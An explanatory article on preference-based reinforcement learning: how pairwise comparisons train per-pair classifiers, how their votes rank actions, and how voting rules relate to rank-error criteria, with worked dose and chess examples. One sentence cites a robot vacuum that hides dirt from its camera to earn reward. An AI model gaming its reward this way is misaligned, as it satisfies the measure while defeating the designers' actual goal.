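# Preference-based reinforcement learning: turning pairwise comparisons into a preference model and choosing actions by vote

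## What does it mean to teach an agent by comparisons?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent usually learns from rewards, which are numbers that a designer attaches to what it does. In preference-based reinforcement learning, it learns instead from judgments of the form "this is better than that", which may compare two actions, two situations or two whole courses of behaviour. The judge may be a person or a program standing in for one. One family of methods trains a classifier for each pair of actions, has every classifier vote on what to do in the current situation, and takes the action with the most votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces both the field and today's human-feedback training to two groups who introduced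 preference-based reinforcement learning independently in 2011.

### The usual setting

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with a probability δ(s′ | s, a) that depends only on s and a, and a reward function pays out a number r(s, a). The agent's rule for acting is its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory: a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

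r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Once the reward function is in place, it settles every comparison: of two trajectories, the better one is the one with the larger sum.

In some tasks, the reward can be measured directly, such as the seconds people wait for a lift or the distance a robot has walked. In others, somebody has to make up the numbers. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of robot soccer, where a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but nobody can say by how much.

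Their more serious example is a simulated cancer trial from Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*, in which patients receive chemotherapy for six months. The state consists of tumour size and toxicity (how badly the drug has affected the patient), and the action is the month's dose. A high dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity. To apply ordinary reinforcement learning, Zhao et al. had to put all outcomes on one scale, and they chose the values 15, 5, 0, −5 and −60. A cure earned 15 and death earned −60, a heavy penalty because overall survival is the main endpoint in most late-stage trials.

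That choice determines how much added risk of death the agent will accept for a better chance of a cure. Suppose a more aggressive treatment raises the chance of a cure by p and the chance of death by q, and changes nothing else. The expected reward changes by 15p − 60q, so the agent will favour the aggressive treatment whenever p is more than four times q. With a penalty of −120, the ratio would have been eight. There is no medical reason for the ratio to be four. Making death infinitely bad would not solve the problem, because every month in this model carries some risk of death. Every policy would then have an expected reward of minus infinity, and the agent could not tell them apart.

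The practical effect of the −60 is less certain. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that Zhao et al. noticed that these numbers strongly influenced the results, but Zhao et al. wrote only that it is "unclear" how changing the numbers would affect the treatments found, and that the question deserves study. So the example shows that the numbers were arbitrary and their effect unknown, which is perhaps already a problem for a treatment plan. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a paper on learning from comparisons of trajectories, suggests that in medicine a single number may be undesirable as well as hard to provide.

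*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists other ways a reward function can go wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up. A reward also often has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and designers find these hard to balance.

### Putting comparisons in place of rewards

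Wirth and colleagues formalize the problem as a Markov decision process with preferences, written (S, A, μ, δ, γ, ρ). These are the states, the actions, the distribution of starting states, the transition probabilities, the discount factor, and ρ, which replaces the reward function. The preference probability ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) is the probability that the judge prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. It is a probability because judges err. If ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 0.8, the judge will pick τ₁ about eight times in ten. The agent doesn't observe this probability, only a finite list of outcomes such as "τ₁ over τ₂" and "τ₅ over τ₃", some of which may contradict each other. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later review, keeps the same definition.

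What should the agent do with the list? For a single comparison, Wirth and colleagues write the objective as maximising

Pr(τ₁ | π) − Pr(τ₂ | π),

the probability that the policy produces the preferred trajectory minus the probability that it produces the other one. With many comparisons these objectives can pull against each other, and the agent needs some way of weighting them. One could argue for giving more weight to comparisons that involve serious accidents. The methods that Wirth and colleagues surveyed all used equal weights.

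So far ρ could be any table of probabilities, but many methods assume more structure. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, assumes that each trajectory has a hidden utility, which is a sum over its steps, and that the preference probability depends only on the difference between the two utilities. The best-known case is the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the logistic function to this difference. Under that assumption a reward function exists but the agent cannot observe it, whereas the general setting does not require one to exist.

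Whether one can exist depends on the structure of the judge's preferences. Fürnkranz and colleagues start from the relation "at least as good as" and define the rest from it:

- Strict preference: the first option is at least as good as the second, and the second is not at least as good as the first. A treatment that the patient survives, against one that the patient does not.
- Indifference: each is at least as good as the other. Two treatments with the same toxicity and the same final tumour size.
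- Incomparability: neither is at least as good as the other. One treatment leaves a smaller tumour, the other causes less toxicity, and the judge declines to trade them off.
- Transitivity: if the first is at least as good as the second, and the second as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third. A goal beats a corner and a corner beats a throw-in, so a goal beats a throw-in.

A reward function rules out both incomparable options and cyclic preferences, because numbers can always be ranked. The 2017 survey calls two options indifferent whenever neither is strictly preferred, which combines "equally good" with "can't say". Some algorithms also give both cases a preference probability of one half. That may be convenient, but a tie gives information about the options, unlike a refusal to compare them.

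Transitivity can also fail between policies, even when the judge ranks trajectories consistently. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary survey from 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz consider calling one policy better than another if it is more likely to produce the better trajectory, and note that this relation can be cyclic. Suppose a judge ranks nine trajectories from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). Policy A produces trajectories 2, 4 and 9 with equal probability, policy B produces 1, 6 and 8, and policy C produces 3, 5 and 7. Of the nine possible pairings between A and B, A has the better trajectory in five. B likewise beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine, so no policy is best by this standard.

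### Actions, states or trajectories

Fürnkranz and colleagues use annotated chess games as an illustration, since these contain several kinds of comparison. Annotators mark moves with symbols that run from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. In one game they discuss, Black's thirteenth move, to g6, is marked "?" (bad), while the alternatives are a5, marked "?!" (dubious), and a capture on c2, marked "??". These symbols amount to action preferences without numerical values. In this position, a5 is better than g6, which is better than the capture.

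An action preference compares two actions in the same state. The algorithm can use it easily because it learns directly which of two available actions to take, but the comparison is hard to make, since the judge has to know where each action is likely to lead.

Annotators also grade positions, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black, and these grades yield state preferences. A position's grade can differ from that of the move leading to it, since the only move that prevents mate is excellent but may still leave a terrible position. State preferences compare different situations, which action preferences cannot do, and they don't require the judge to consider particular actions. But the judge still has to predict how play will continue from each state, and the algorithm has to know which actions lead to the better state before it can act on the judgment. The preliminary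 survey interprets "s₁ is better than s₂" as holding whatever the agent does in either state, while the 2017 survey interprets it as meaning that the best action in s₁ beats every action in s₂. The later interpretation seems more sensible, since a player can usually throw away a won position.

With trajectory preferences, the judge compares two complete courses of behaviour and picks one. Wirth and colleagues consider this arguably the least demanding task for the judge, because the outcomes are visible. For example, one robot arm moved smoothly to its target and the other jerked. The algorithm must then work out which of perhaps hundreds of actions made the difference, a difficulty known as the temporal credit assignment problem. It gets worse if the trajectories begin in different states, since one may have looked better only because it had an easier start. In 2017 Wirth and colleagues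 knew of no algorithm that could handle this case.

Formally, trajectory preferences are the general case. An action preference in state s is a preference between two one-step trajectories, (s, a₁) and (s, a₂), and a state preference becomes a set of such preferences.

### Better now or better in the long run

"Action a is better than action b" can mean that a has a better immediate result or that a leads to a better future. Whether the agent can use the comparison depends on which meaning is intended.

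Suppose a task has two states, s and s′. In s, action a earns 1 and ends the task, while action b earns nothing and leads to s′. In s′, action c earns some positive amount x, action d earns nothing, and either one ends the task. A judge who looks only at immediate results will prefer a to b in s and c to d in s′, whatever x is. But without discounting, the agent should choose a if x is 0.5, and b and then c if x is 10. Because the judge gives the same answers in both cases, no algorithm could recover the right behaviour from those answers. Short-term comparisons only rank actions within a state, so they can't be used to weigh a loss in one state against a gain in another.

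A judge who thinks of the long run, and assumes that the agent will act well later, prefers b to a exactly when x is greater than 1. This preference already takes later states into account. The best action in this sense has, by definition, the highest expected total reward available from that state, so an agent that takes the preferred action in every state follows an optimal policy. The agent still needs a way to choose actions in states that nobody has judged.

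This requires the judge to know what good behaviour looks like from then on. Fürnkranz and colleagues get around this requirement by supplying a policy. From state s, the agent simulates roll-outs in which it takes either action a or action b and then follows the supplied policy to the end, and the judge compares the results. The judge no longer needs foresight, but the answer now depends on the policy. If the policy picks the worthless action d in s′, every roll-out that begins with b earns nothing, and a wins even when x is 10. Action b wins only after the policy has switched to c. These comparisons therefore show how to improve on the current policy, and the agent has to collect new ones as the policy changes.

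The same question arises in recent work on human feedback, where judges often see short fragments of behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes two models of how they choose. In the partial-return model, they compare the reward collected within each fragment, and in the regret model, they compare how far each fragment falls short of the best behaviour available. When x is 10, a partial-return judge prefers the fragment in which the agent takes a, because it earned 1, while a regret judge prefers the one with b, because taking a gave up 9. An algorithm that assumes the wrong model will misinterpret the judge's answer, even if it is honest.

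### What the agent learns from a comparison

According to Wirth and colleagues, an algorithm can use comparisons to learn a policy directly, a preference model, or a reward function, which they call a utility function. One comparison from the cancer model, with invented figures, can illustrate all three. Two trajectories start from the same state s. Trajectory τ₁ begins with a high dose and τ₂ with a low one, and the same policy sets the doses after that. In τ₁, toxicity peaks at 1.2 and the tumour ends at size 0.4. In τ₂, toxicity peaks at 0.8 and the tumour ends at size 1.5. Under the comparison rule Fürnkranz and colleagues used for this model, the pair is incomparable because each treatment is better on one measure. In this example, a physician is willing to choose and prefers τ₁.

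An algorithm can learn a policy directly by changing it so that τ₁ becomes more probable relative to τ₂, which here means giving the high dose more often in s. The survey describes two ways to do this. Wilson and colleagues (2012) kept a probability distribution over policies and shifted it towards those whose trajectories lie closer to τ₁ than to τ₂. This requires a measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to define in many domains. Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2013, 2014) compared policies with each other. If two policies had produced τ₁ and τ₂, the comparison would count as one win for the first. This method needed no distance measure, but a win over one policy could not be reused against another, so it needed a great many comparisons.

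To learn a preference model, the algorithm turns the comparison into a training example in which the high dose is preferred to the low dose in state s. It can attribute the difference in outcome to the first dose because the same policy was followed afterwards. A classifier trained on many such examples predicts which of the two doses is better for a patient who wasn't in the comparisons, but not how much better. The algorithm combines the predictions for all pairs of doses to rank the doses in each state, and derives a policy from the rankings.

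A reward function U fits the comparison if U(τ₁) > U(τ₂). Suppose that U subtracts v points per unit of peak toxicity and w points per unit of final tumour size. Then the physician's choice means that 1.2v + 0.4w is less than 0.8v + 1.5w, so v is less than 2.75w. Further comparisons narrow the range, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise U. Conveniently, U also scores trajectories that no physician has looked at, but any error in U affects those scores too. This method still uses an exchange rate between harms, but infers it from the physician's choices, whereas the −60 was set by hand.

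Fürnkranz and colleagues argue for the preference model as a compromise between learning exact utilities and learning only the best action. An agent can act well without exact utilities, but a policy that specifies only the best action doesn't show which alternatives are worth trying. A ranking of the actions in each state identifies both the best action and the runner-up.

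## How do comparisons become classifiers?

A preference model for control has to rank the available actions in states that nobody has judged. Researchers studied this problem as label ranking before applying it to reinforcement learning.

### Label ranking

In ordinary classification, a program takes an input, such as a photograph, and predicts one label from a fixed list. In label ranking, it puts the whole list in order for that input. In *Pairwise Preference Learning and Ranking* (2003), Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier train the program on inputs that each come with some pairwise preferences between labels. They assume every input has a true ranking, but the recorded preferences may cover only part of it and may contain mistakes.

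This applies to control when the state is the input and the actions are the labels. Preferring label i over label j for an input then means preferring action i over action j in that state. The comparisons must already reflect any long-term consequences, as they do when they come from roll-outs.

Classification is the special case in which we know only the best label. With m labels, this gives m − 1 preferences, one for the best label over each of the others, and none among the others. A recording of the action an expert took in each state gives the same kind of preferences, if we trust the expert to have chosen the best action.

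### One classifier for each pair

Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences* (2008), break the problem into yes/no questions. Their method, learning by pairwise comparison, works as follows:

1. Number the actions from 1 to m and set up an empty data set for every pair (i, j) with i < j. There are m(m−1)/2 pairs, which makes 3 for three actions and 45 for ten.
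2. Go through the recorded comparisons. If the judge compared i and j in state s, add s to the data set for that pair, with the target 1 if the judge preferred i and 0 if the judge preferred j. If the judge didn't compare them in s, leave s out of that data set.
3. Train a binary classifier Mᵢⱼ on each data set. Any kind will do, such as a decision tree or logistic regression.
4. In a new state, run all the classifiers. Some kinds output only 0 or 1. Others output a number in between, which serves as an estimate of the preference probability of i over j. The estimate for j over i is 1 − Mᵢⱼ(s).

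The classifiers' outputs must then be combined into a ranking, most simply by counting each one as a vote. These data sets cannot record a verdict of "equally good", and Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier concede that their method cannot distinguish it from a missing comparison.

This example uses invented data and is based on the cancer model. The physician can give a high dose, a low dose or no dose, and three yes/no features describe the patient's state.

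| State | Large tumour | High toxicity | Tumour growing | Physician's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | high ≻ low, low ≻ none |
| 2 | no | no | yes | high ≻ low, high ≻ none |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | low ≻ high, low ≻ none |
| 4 | no | yes | no | none ≻ low, none ≻ high |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | low ≻ high, high ≻ none |

The data set for high against low contains states 1, 2, 3 and 5, with targets 1, 1, 0 and 0. State 4 is missing because the physician didn't compare those two doses there. Suppose the classifier may use only one feature. Tumour size doesn't work, since states 1 and 3 both have large tumours but different targets. Growth doesn't work either, since states 1 and 5 match on growth but have different targets. Toxicity fits all four states, so the rule is "high over low if toxicity is not high". The data set for low against none contains states 1, 3 and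 4. Only tumour size fits these, so the rule is "low over none if the tumour is large". The data set for high against none contains states 2, 4 and 5. Only growth fits these, so the rule is "high over none if the tumour is growing".

Suppose a new patient has a large, growing tumour and high toxicity, a combination that isn't in the table. The three rules predict low dose over high dose, low dose over no dose, and high dose over no dose. These predictions form a consistent ranking, with the low dose first, the high dose second and no dose last.

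The rules do less well on state 5, although it was in the training data. They rank a low dose above a high one, a high dose above none, and no dose above a low one, which is a cycle. The physician's two answers for this state imply that a low dose is better than none, but nobody recorded that comparison, so the classifier for low against none was not trained on it. It learned from other patients that small tumours call for no dose.

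Hüllermeier and colleagues acknowledge that training the classifiers independently is "not fully legitimate". If the preference probabilities come from any probability distribution over rankings, they must satisfy

P(i ≻ j) ≥ P(i ≻ k) + P(k ≻ j) − 1

for any three labels. In state 5, with i as low, j as none and k as high, the right-hand side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the left-hand side is 0. The authors found such violations to be uncommon in practice. They leave it to the voting step to turn an inconsistent set of predictions into a ranking.

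### Which comparisons are worth having

A judge will rarely compare every pair of actions in every state. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier used a simulated decision problem to test how much the missing comparisons matter. The labels to be ranked were an agent's actions. The agent does not know which of ten conditions the world is in. The input gives the probability of each condition, and the correct ranking orders the actions by expected utility. The researchers trained decision trees on 1,000 inputs and tested them on another 1,000.

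With ten actions and all 45 comparisons for each input, the method put the wrong action first in 15.8% of test cases. With only the nine comparisons that involve the best action, the error was 16.7%. With only the other 36, it rose to 24.3%. An agent that only needs to pick one action can therefore manage with far fewer comparisons, provided they involve the best action. Dropping comparisons at random did more harm, although the rankings were still reasonable with about half the comparisons gone.

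Noise did surprisingly little damage to the predicted rankings. When coin flips replaced 80% of the comparisons, so that each was correct with probability 0.6, the rankings still had a correlation above 0.8 with the true ones (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The paper suggests that the method is robust because a wrong comparison affects only one classifier, which has limited influence on the ranking. But these errors were independent, whereas a judge who always got the same pair wrong would train that pair's classifier to make the same mistake.

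### Training cost and memory

Training 45 classifiers for ten actions takes less computation than the number of classifiers may suggest, because each comparison goes into only one data set. With n states and an average of d comparisons per state, the data sets together contain n·d examples. In the dose example, five states with an average of two comparisons each give 10 examples, split into data sets of 4, 3 and 3. If the judge compares every pair of the m actions in every state, d is m(m−1)/2 and the total is quadratic in the number of actions. If we know only the best action in each state, d is m − 1 and the total is linear.

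Many learning algorithms slow down more than proportionally as the data grows, which favours small data sets. Suppose training on m examples takes time mᵃ, with a ≥ 1. Each of the n states contributes at most one comparison to each pair, so the data set for pair (i, j) has nᵢⱼ ≤ n examples and takes time nᵢⱼᵃ ≤ nᵃ⁻¹·nᵢⱼ. The data sets contain n·d examples in total, so training on all of them takes at most nᵃ⁻¹·(n·d) = d·nᵃ.

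Constraint classification, the obvious alternative to training separate classifiers, turns each comparison into two examples and combines them all in one large data set, so training takes time (2dn)ᵃ. With 1,000 states, ten actions, all 45 pairs of actions compared in each state and a quadratic-time algorithm, training the separate classifiers takes 45 × 1,000² = 45 million steps. Training on the single data set takes 90,000² = 8.1 billion steps, and each example also has ten times as many features.

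Memory is a bigger problem. A linear classifier stores one weight per feature, so with ℓ features and m actions, the pairwise method stores about ℓ·m²/2 weights, compared with ℓ·m for a method that scores each action separately. With 20 features and ten actions, that is 900 weights compared with 200, a difference that hardly matters. With 1,000 actions, it is about 10 million compared with 20,000, and the agent has to run 499,500 classifiers to rank the actions in a single state. If the agent needs only the top action, a faster procedure can find the winner of the vote without running every classifier, but it still has to store them all.

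Ten thousand comparisons spread over 499,500 pairs would also leave nearly all the classifiers with no training data. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier think this is probably the main limitation of their technique.

Compressing the table of preferences can save memory. In *Multi-Prototype Label Ranking with Novel Pairwise-to-Total-Rank Aggregation* (2013), Grbovic, Djuric and Vucetic keep a limited number of typical inputs, each with an m × m table of preference probabilities. For a new input, they predict a weighted average of the tables of nearby typical inputs. For large m, they propose replacing each table with a product of much smaller matrices. Unlike using separate classifiers, this assumes that the preferences follow a few common patterns.

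### One model for all pairs

The alternative is a single model that takes both options as input. *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (Tesauro, 1989) used one for backgammon. Tesauro trained a neural network to take the two board positions that would result from two possible moves and output 1 if the expert preferred the first and 0 if the expert preferred the second.

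An unconstrained network of this kind can contradict itself. It may favour position a over b when a comes first in the input, and b over a when b comes first. Separate classifiers avoid this because there is only one per pair, and the reverse answer is 1 minus its output by definition. Tesauro solved the problem by building the network from two identical halves that each see one position. Each half reduces its position to a number, f(a) or f(b), and the two numbers enter the output with opposite signs. With a logistic output, the network computes

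P(a ≻ b) = σ(f(a) − f(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, swapping the two positions changes the output from p to 1 − p. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which also rules out cycles of preferences. Tesauro's network therefore learned a utility function for positions, although he trained it only on comparisons.

The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. On the largest and hardest class of positions, the network chose the same move as he did 65% of the time, compared with 58% for an earlier network that scored moves one at a time. It did this with about 300 weights instead of 8,000. The complete program won 64% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, up from 59%. Tesauro had also changed the description of the board, so the improvement may not be due entirely to comparison training.

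Complementary answers do not by themselves rule out cycles. Cohen, Schapire and Singer, in *Learning to Order Things* (1999), combine several existing rankings, for example from different search engines, into one preference function:

PREF(u, v) = Σ wᵢ·Rᵢ(u, v).

Here Rᵢ(u, v) is 1 if engine i ranks page u above page v, 0 if it ranks u below v, and ½ if it doesn't rank both. The weights wᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1, so PREF(u, v) and PREF(v, u) also sum to 1. But if three engines with equal weights rank three pages as abc, bca and cab, PREF is 2/3 for a over b, b over c, and c over a.

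To learn the weights, the algorithm multiplies each engine's weight by βˡᵒˢˢ after every round of feedback, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The loss is the share of the user's comparisons that that engine got wrong (an abstention counts as half wrong), and β is a constant between 0 and 1. A single comparison can therefore change the predictions for every pair of pages.

For any other shared model g(s, a, b) with outputs between 0 and 1, the average ½[g(s, a, b) + 1 − g(s, b, a)] always gives complementary answers. It requires two evaluations instead of one and, like PREF, can still produce cycles.

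Which design is better depends largely on whether the actions have useful descriptions. If the actions are doses in milligrams, a shared model can use a comparison of 10 with 20 to help it compare 12 with 18, or to judge a dose that nobody has tried. Its size need not grow with the number of actions. Separate classifiers ignore the dose values, so data on one pair doesn't help with another, and they can't handle a new dose. But each can fit its own pair without affecting the rest, whereas a shared model that is too simple for some pairs may fit all of them less well. Separate classifiers seem more natural for a handful of actions with little in common, such as "operate" and "wait".

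### The 2008 experiments

Hüllermeier and colleagues compared separate classifiers with two methods that learn one score for each label and sort the labels by score. These were constraint classification, in several versions, and a log-linear model, which adjusts its scores step by step to reduce ranking errors. All the methods were linear, so the results should depend more on how they used the comparisons than on how flexible they were.

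Five of the ten data sets were standard classification problems, with rankings made by training a simple probabilistic classifier and sorting the labels by its predicted probabilities. The other five came from measurements of 2,465 yeast genes, and the task was to rank points in time by how active a gene had been. The table gives accuracy as Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of labels, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. The results for constraint classification are from its fast version, which processes examples one at a time.

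| Data set | Labels | Tau: pairwise | Tau: constraint | Tau: log-linear | Training time in seconds (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 3 | 0.885 | 0.836 | 0.818 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.83 |
| wine | 3 | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.06 / 0.02 / 0.58 |
| glass | 6 | 0.882 | 0.846 | 0.817 | 0.13 / 0.61 / 1.5 |
| vowel | 11 | 0.647 | 0.623 | 0.601 | 0.93 / 12 / 36 |
| vehicle | 4 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.770 | 0.44 / 1.8 / 2.2 |
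| spo (yeast) | 11 | 0.140 | 0.138 | 0.132 | 11 / 344 / 62 |
| heat (yeast) | 6 | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.125 | 3.1 / 61 / 17 |
| dtt (yeast) | 4 | 0.174 | 0.180 | 0.167 | 1.2 / 20 / 2.5 |
| cold (yeast) | 4 | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.209 | 1.2 / 21 / 3.0 |
| diau (yeast) | 7 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.321 | 4.3 / 84 / 27 |

The methods were close in accuracy. The pairwise method had the highest tau on six data sets, but on the yeast data its lead was smaller than the variation between test runs. No method did well on yeast, since a tau of 0.14 means ordering 57 of 100 pairs correctly. An agent mostly needs the top label, and the pairwise method was best or tied for best at predicting it on four of the five classification problems. Its largest lead was on the vowel data, where it was correct 51% of the time, against 43% and 41% for the other methods.

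The pairwise method's speed advantage is much clearer. It trained fastest on every data set except wine. A version of constraint classification that used support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, took more than seven days on spo. Prediction was slower with separate classifiers, but it took under a tenth of a second even on spo.

Removing labels from the training rankings made all the methods less accurate, but the log-linear model lost the least accuracy. The researchers think the pairwise method is more flexible because it uses a quadratic number of models, and that this flexibility helps when data is plentiful but hurts when it is scarce. In later tests by Grbovic and colleagues on 22 data sets, separate classifiers put 24.6% of label pairs in the wrong order on average, compared with 32.2% for the log-linear model. With 60% of the labels missing, the figures were 27.0% and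 33.1%. But only the separate classifiers could learn curved boundaries, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of pairwise training itself.

### Calibration

A classifier's outputs are useful as probabilities only if the classifier is calibrated. This means that among all the states where it outputs 0.7, the judge prefers the first action in 70%, and likewise for every other value.

A classifier's output only has to fall on the correct side of one half to give the right yes/no answer. Weighted voting adds up the probabilities for each action, so its result also depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Suppose the true preference probabilities in some state are 0.6 for *a* over *b*, 0.6 for *a* over *c* and 0.6 for *b* over *c*. Then *a* collects 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, *b* collects 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and *c* collects 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so *a* wins. If the classifier for *b* against *c* is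 overconfident and outputs 0.95, *b*'s total rises to 1.35 and *b* wins, even though every classifier still favours the right action in its pair and the overconfident one doesn't involve *a*.

Calibration is necessary for correct probabilities but does not guarantee them. Suppose the physician prefers the high dose to the low one in 90% of the states with low toxicity and in 10% of those with high toxicity, and that both kinds are equally common. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 is then perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing a dose. Weighted voting needs the right probability in each state, while calibration only requires each output to be right on average over the states that share it.

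The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The predictions are grouped into bins, and the error is the average gap between the mean prediction in a bin and the fraction that come true, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If one bin has 60 predictions that average 0.7 and 60% come true, and another has 40 that average 0.9 and 85% come true, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

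In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of several label ranking methods on real data about films and politics. Separate pairwise classifiers had the best calibration on pairs. The researchers then converted the classifiers' outputs into one positive score θ per label, choosing the scores so that θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ) came as close as possible to the predicted probabilities. After this conversion, calibration was poor. Ten labels have 45 pairwise probabilities but only ten scores, so the scores generally cannot reproduce all the probabilities.

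Good accuracy doesn't ensure good calibration either. Thies and colleagues also tested reward models, which score a language model's candidate answers, and found that the better calibrated ones tended to be more accurate, but not always. A common remedy for poor calibration is to fit a second, very simple model that maps a classifier's raw scores to probabilities. Hüllermeier and colleagues used logistic regression to do this for their support vector machines, whose raw scores are not probabilities.

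## How are the classifiers' votes counted, and what does each rule optimise?

An action's vote count in state s is the sum of the classifier outputs in its favour:

k(s, a) = Σ C(a ≻ b | s), summed over every action b other than a.

C(a ≻ b | s) is the classifier's output for "a is preferred to b in s". Wirth and colleagues' policy always takes the action with the highest count.

Plain voting rounds each output to 0 or 1 before adding, so k(s, a) is the number of actions that a beats according to the classifiers. Weighted voting adds the outputs without rounding. Each classifier contributes one vote in total under both rules, so the counts for m actions add up to m(m−1)/2. Plain counts are whole numbers and often tie. Programs usually break ties at random or in favour of the action that was most often best in the training data.

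The two rules can choose different actions. Suppose the classifiers for three actions output 0.55 for A over B, 0.55 for A over C and 0.95 for B over C.

| Action | Plain votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 |
| B | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40 |
| C | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 |

Plain voting picks A, which narrowly beats both of its rivals, while weighted voting picks B, which narrowly loses to A but beats C almost every time. If the output for B over C were below 0.65, A would have the highest weighted count too. Plain voting ignores the size of a win and depends only on which side of one half each output falls. If the output for A over B dropped from 0.55 to 0.49, a whole vote would move from A to B and B would win, but the weighted counts of A and B would change by only 0.06 each.

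### Weighted voting and the squared rank error

Hüllermeier and colleagues proved that weighted voting is optimal for one measure of error. They assume that each state has a probability distribution over rankings of the actions, and that the classifiers output the exact pairwise probabilities of this distribution.

An action's rank is 1 plus the number of actions ahead of it. Its expected rank r(a) is therefore 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other action is ahead:

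r(a) = 1 + Σ P(b ≻ a) = 1 + Σ (1 − P(a ≻ b)) = 1 + (m − 1) − k(s, a) = m − k(s, a).

So the expected rank is the number of actions minus the weighted count. In the example, the expected ranks are 3 − 1.10 = 1.90 for A, 1.60 for B and 2.50 for C. One distribution over rankings that produces the example's probabilities gives ABC probability 0.50, ACB 0.05 and BCA 0.45. A then comes first 55% of the time and last 45%, so its average rank is 1.90, as above.

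Now suppose the agent predicts a ranking that puts action a in position t(a), while its true rank R(a) is random. The squared rank error is the sum of (t(a) − R(a))² over all actions. For each action, the expected error splits into two parts:

E[(t(a) − R(a))²] = Var(R(a)) + (t(a) − r(a))².

The variance is the same whatever the agent predicts, so the best prediction minimises the sum of (t(a) − r(a))², where t(a) is the expected rank of action a and r(a) is its predicted rank. If a prediction places a below b although a has the lower expected rank, swapping the two reduces the sum by 2·(t(a) − t(b))·(r(b) − r(a)), which is positive. The best prediction therefore sorts the actions by expected rank, lowest first, which is the same as sorting them by weighted count, highest first.

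For the distribution above, the weighted ranking BAC has an expected squared error of 2.2, compared with 2.8 for the plain ranking ABC. ABC does badly when the true ranking is BCA, because it puts A two places too high, and squaring makes that count four times as much as an error of one place. Squared rank error is also called the Spearman criterion. The Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(m(m² − 1)), where D is the squared rank error, so minimising D maximises the correlation.

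Weighted voting is closely related to the Borda count, an election rule in which each ballot gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last. An action with rank R gets m − R points, so its expected score is m − r(a), which is its weighted count.

Hüllermeier and colleagues admit that exact pairwise probabilities are a "relatively strong assumption" that can at best hold approximately. Their derivation covers an agent that acts only on the top of the ranking, even though the criterion scores the whole ranking, because the action with the highest weighted count has the lowest expected rank. It is less clear whether an agent should minimise expected rank, since ranks treat the step from first to second as equal to the step from second to third, even if the second-best treatment is nearly as good as the best and the third is fatal.

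### The number of misordered pairs

The Kendall criterion counts the pairs of actions that the predicted ranking puts in the wrong order. Its expected value is the sum, over all pairs in which the prediction has a above b, of the pairwise probability that b belongs above a. In the example, ABC has an expected 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.95 misordered pairs, and BAC has 0.55 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 1.05. No other order has a lower expected count than ABC, so minimising this criterion puts A first.

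Plain voting gives the same ranking, and it minimises the Kendall criterion whenever the majority preferences are free of cycles and ties. Following the majority, meaning the side with probability above one half, gives the fewest expected errors on any single pair. Without cycles or ties, one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, so it has the fewest expected errors overall. In that ranking the top action beats m − 1 others, the next beats m − 2, and so on, so plain voting finds it.

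When the pairwise preferences form a cycle, counting votes may not give the ranking with the fewest expected pairwise errors. *Classification by Pairwise Coupling* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1998) gives an example with probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A. Plain voting ties, with one vote for each action. The ranking with the fewest expected errors, which is the Kendall criterion, is ABC, at 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.0. It contradicts only the narrowest majority, C over A. Weighted voting, which optimises the Spearman criterion, gives ACB, with 1.3 for A, 0.9 for C and 0.8 for B. The two criteria agree on the best action but not on the runner-up.

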